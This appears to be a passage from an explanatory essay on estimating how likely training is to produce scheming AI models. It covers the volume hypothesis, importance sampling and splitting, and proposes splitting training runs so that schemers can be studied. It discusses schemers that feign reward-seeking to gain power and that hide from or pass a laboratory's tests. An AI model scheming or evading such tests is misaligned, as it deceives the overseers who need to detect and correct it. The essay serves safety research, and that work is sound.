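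The probabilities on the left are the chances that training ends in each kind of solution. V is the probability that randomly drawn weights land in that kind of solution, and d is how many times more likely training is to end there than a random draw is to land there.

In the invented recipe described at the start, schemers made up 30% of the random weights that earned full reward but only 0.2% of the training runs. The volume ratio of schemers to non-schemers is 3 to 7, so the density ratio must be about 1 to 214.

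### Whether training follows volume

Under the volume hypothesis, the second term is small, so networks generalise well mainly because good solutions fill much more of the space than bad ones, as Huang and colleagues suggested.

Scherlis and Belrose find the idea plausible, but they think its strongest form, in which training amounts to random sampling from the weights that fit the data, is probably false for real networks. In a simple model they work through, this form fails even within a single region, because training pulls the weights together much faster along steep directions than along flat ones. They endorse a weaker form, in which volume predicts how often training ends in each region but not where it ends inside that region. They say that confirming or refuting any specific version will take more research.

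The strongest published challenge is *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024). In an earlier study, Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until a network fitted a handful of training images, a method called guess and check. They found that these networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein noticed that the trained networks in that study had started from unusually large weights, which made training stall early.

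Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 small networks for each method, each of which fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, trained networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessed ones 82.8%. With standard starting weights, the trained networks' accuracy rose to 96.3%, while that of the guessed ones stayed about the same. When they trained guessed networks that already fitted the data, almost all of them improved. They concluded that the networks that generalise best fill only a small part of the volume that fits the data, and that training finds them anyway.

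They also found that wider networks did better after training but not after guessing, so this benefit must come from the optimiser. Adding layers hurt the guessed networks and either hurt the trained ones or left them unchanged, which points to the architecture. These results are limited to very small training sets, because guess and check soon becomes impossible as the training set grows. A guesser with no bias would fit 16 yes-or-no labels once in 65,536 attempts and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion.

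Other studies had supported the hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) measured volumes of weight space for a small network that separates points on a spiral. Among weight settings that fitted the training data, those with very high test accuracy took up the most volume.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suspected that the studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. To test this, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed for quantities that vary over many orders of magnitude. The algorithm takes a random walk through settings of the weights and records the training and test accuracy at each step. Each visit to a combination of accuracies adds a penalty that makes the walk less likely to return to it, which gradually pushes the walk into combinations that random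 draws would never reach. The sizes of the penalties needed to make the walk visit all combinations equally often give their relative volumes.

The networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The results for the simplest network, trained on handwritten digits, were as follows.

| Training images | Typical accuracy of random networks that fit them | Average accuracy after gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
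|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also shrank with more data in most of the other comparisons. Mingard and colleagues similarly found that training matched random draws more closely as they increased the number of training images from 1,000 to 20,000. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data is scarce, and that volume better predicts which solutions training finds as data accumulates.

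The remaining gap is larger than it looks because volume falls off very steeply on either side of the typical accuracy. Even with 600 images, a random draw would almost never be as accurate as a trained network. Volume can therefore be used to predict a trained network's accuracy to within several points, but using it to estimate the probability of a particular outcome may give an answer that is wrong by many orders of magnitude. The dispute over schemers is about a probability of this kind.

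It is also unclear whether more data would help with schemers. More images narrow the range of networks that fit the training data, because networks that generalise badly get some of the new images wrong. A schemer gets new training examples right, so the data might never separate it from an honest model. The optimiser's bias towards some solutions could then still matter however much data there was.

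Scherlis and Belrose suggest avoiding the hypothesis by measuring the basin of attraction, the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. For schemers, this would estimate p. But the measurement has to begin from at least one set of starting weights that leads to a schemer under the ordinary recipe, and a laboratory with fifty clean runs doesn't have one.

### Making a rare event common and correcting for it

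Rare-event simulation works with the random process itself, so it needs neither the volume of a region nor a theory of how training relates to it. A coin game shows how. In a game of twenty fair coin flips, the chance of getting all heads is one in 1,048,576, so someone who plays 1,000 times will almost certainly never see it.

With importance sampling, the player uses a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Twenty heads now come up in about 122 of every 1,000 games, or 12.2%. Because the biased coin makes this result more likely by a known factor, each success is given a weight of (0.5/0.9)^20, about 0.0000078. Multiplying 12.2% by this weight gives about 0.00000095, the probability of twenty heads with a fair coin.

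Splitting keeps the fair coin but runs the game in stages. A thousand players each toss five times, and about 31 of them get five heads. The organiser removes the others, copies the 31 until there are a thousand players again, and has them all toss five more times. After four stages, the estimated chance of twenty heads in a row is the product of the four survival rates. Each rate is close to 1/32, and (1/32)^4 is one in 1,048,576. This takes 20,000 tosses, whereas playing complete games until one success was likely would take about 20 million.

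In general, splitting uses a score s that rises as the event comes closer, and a ladder of levels L_1 < L_2 < … < L_K, of which the last is the event itself:

$$\Pr(s\ge L_K)=\Pr(s\ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}).$$

Splitting saves work only if the score measures progress. In the coin game, everyone can see who is still on course after five tosses. But a safe with a twenty-digit combination stays shut with nineteen correct digits just as it does with none, so splitting would be no better than guessing.

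### Rare-event simulation in language models

Researchers have started to use these methods to estimate how often a single trained language model produces a rare output. An early example is the importance sampling in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that this method often finds no inputs that trigger the rarest outputs, and so estimates their probability as zero.

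They use splitting instead, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their score is based on how strongly the model favours the rare output. They search among the model's internal activations, which can change smoothly, whereas text can only change by whole words or parts of words. On models with one to four layers, this method was often more accurate than the strongest alternative when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The alternative tended to overestimate, so it was the better choice when missing a danger was the worse mistake. The search relies on an approximate description of which activations are normal, so errors in that description affect the estimate.

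*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much depends on the score. The researchers had a small model continue a children's story and estimated how often the continuation would be toxic. From more than a million ordinary samples, they found a rate of about 1.2 in 100,000 for one opening. They then tried to recover this figure from 14,336 samples by splitting, which means copying the half-written stories that seemed most likely to turn toxic.

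Sorting the stories at random produced an estimate of zero in 91% of attempts and was less efficient than ordinary sampling. Sorting them by how toxic the text already was also proved less efficient, since a story that will turn toxic may show no sign of it in the first few words. The best method grouped stories by the model's internal activations early on and switched to the toxicity score later, which made it about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. The sorting rule never biased the average estimate, but a bad rule made the individual estimates useless.

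### Splitting a training run

These studies again measure only one finished model at a time. A laboratory could in principle apply the same methods to training itself.

To use importance sampling, a laboratory would have to make schemers more common by a factor that it can calculate. Suppose that 1% of all possible data orders put most of the text about AI training near the beginning, and that the laboratory suspects these orders produce schemers. It could use them in half of its runs and give each of those runs a weight of 0.01/0.5, or one fiftieth. It can calculate this weight because it knows how likely each order is. If it instead rewarded the model for deception, as Hubinger's team did, no such factor would exist, because the ordinary recipe never trains with that reward. Those runs could produce a deceptive model, but they couldn't be used to estimate how likely ordinary training is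 to produce one.

The product formula for splitting has the same form as the earlier breakdown of p into three conditions: the model understands its training, it has a goal beyond the episode, and it seeks reward to gain power. Suppose the conditions arise in that order, one in each third of training, and each has a 10% chance once the previous one holds, so p is 0.1%. The laboratory starts 100 runs and stops them after the first third. It keeps the roughly ten models that understand their training, copies them until it has 100 again, and continues each copy with a different data order. After two more rounds, it has used the compute of 100 full runs and should have about ten schemers to study. A hundred ordinary runs would have had less than a 10% chance of producing even one.

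At best, the resulting estimate of p would typically be off by about half its true value. Copies of the same model share their starting weights and everything they learned before the split. If those already decide the outcome, ten schemers with one common ancestor provide little more evidence than a single run.

The laboratory would also need to see the differences early enough to act on them. Whether it could is one of the open questions that Hebbar and Hubinger listed. Results from Pythia are discouraging, because the training maps of van der Wal and colleagues predicted final accuracy reliably only after most of the training was over, when there was little left to save.

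Scheming might be easier to estimate in one respect, because a laboratory can measure its first two ingredients in half-trained models that have no reason to hide them yet. These ingredients are what a model knows about its own training and how far into the future its goals extend. In the last stage, some of the models would gain a reason to pass whatever test the laboratory uses, so the final factor in the product would again depend on how many schemers that test can catch.
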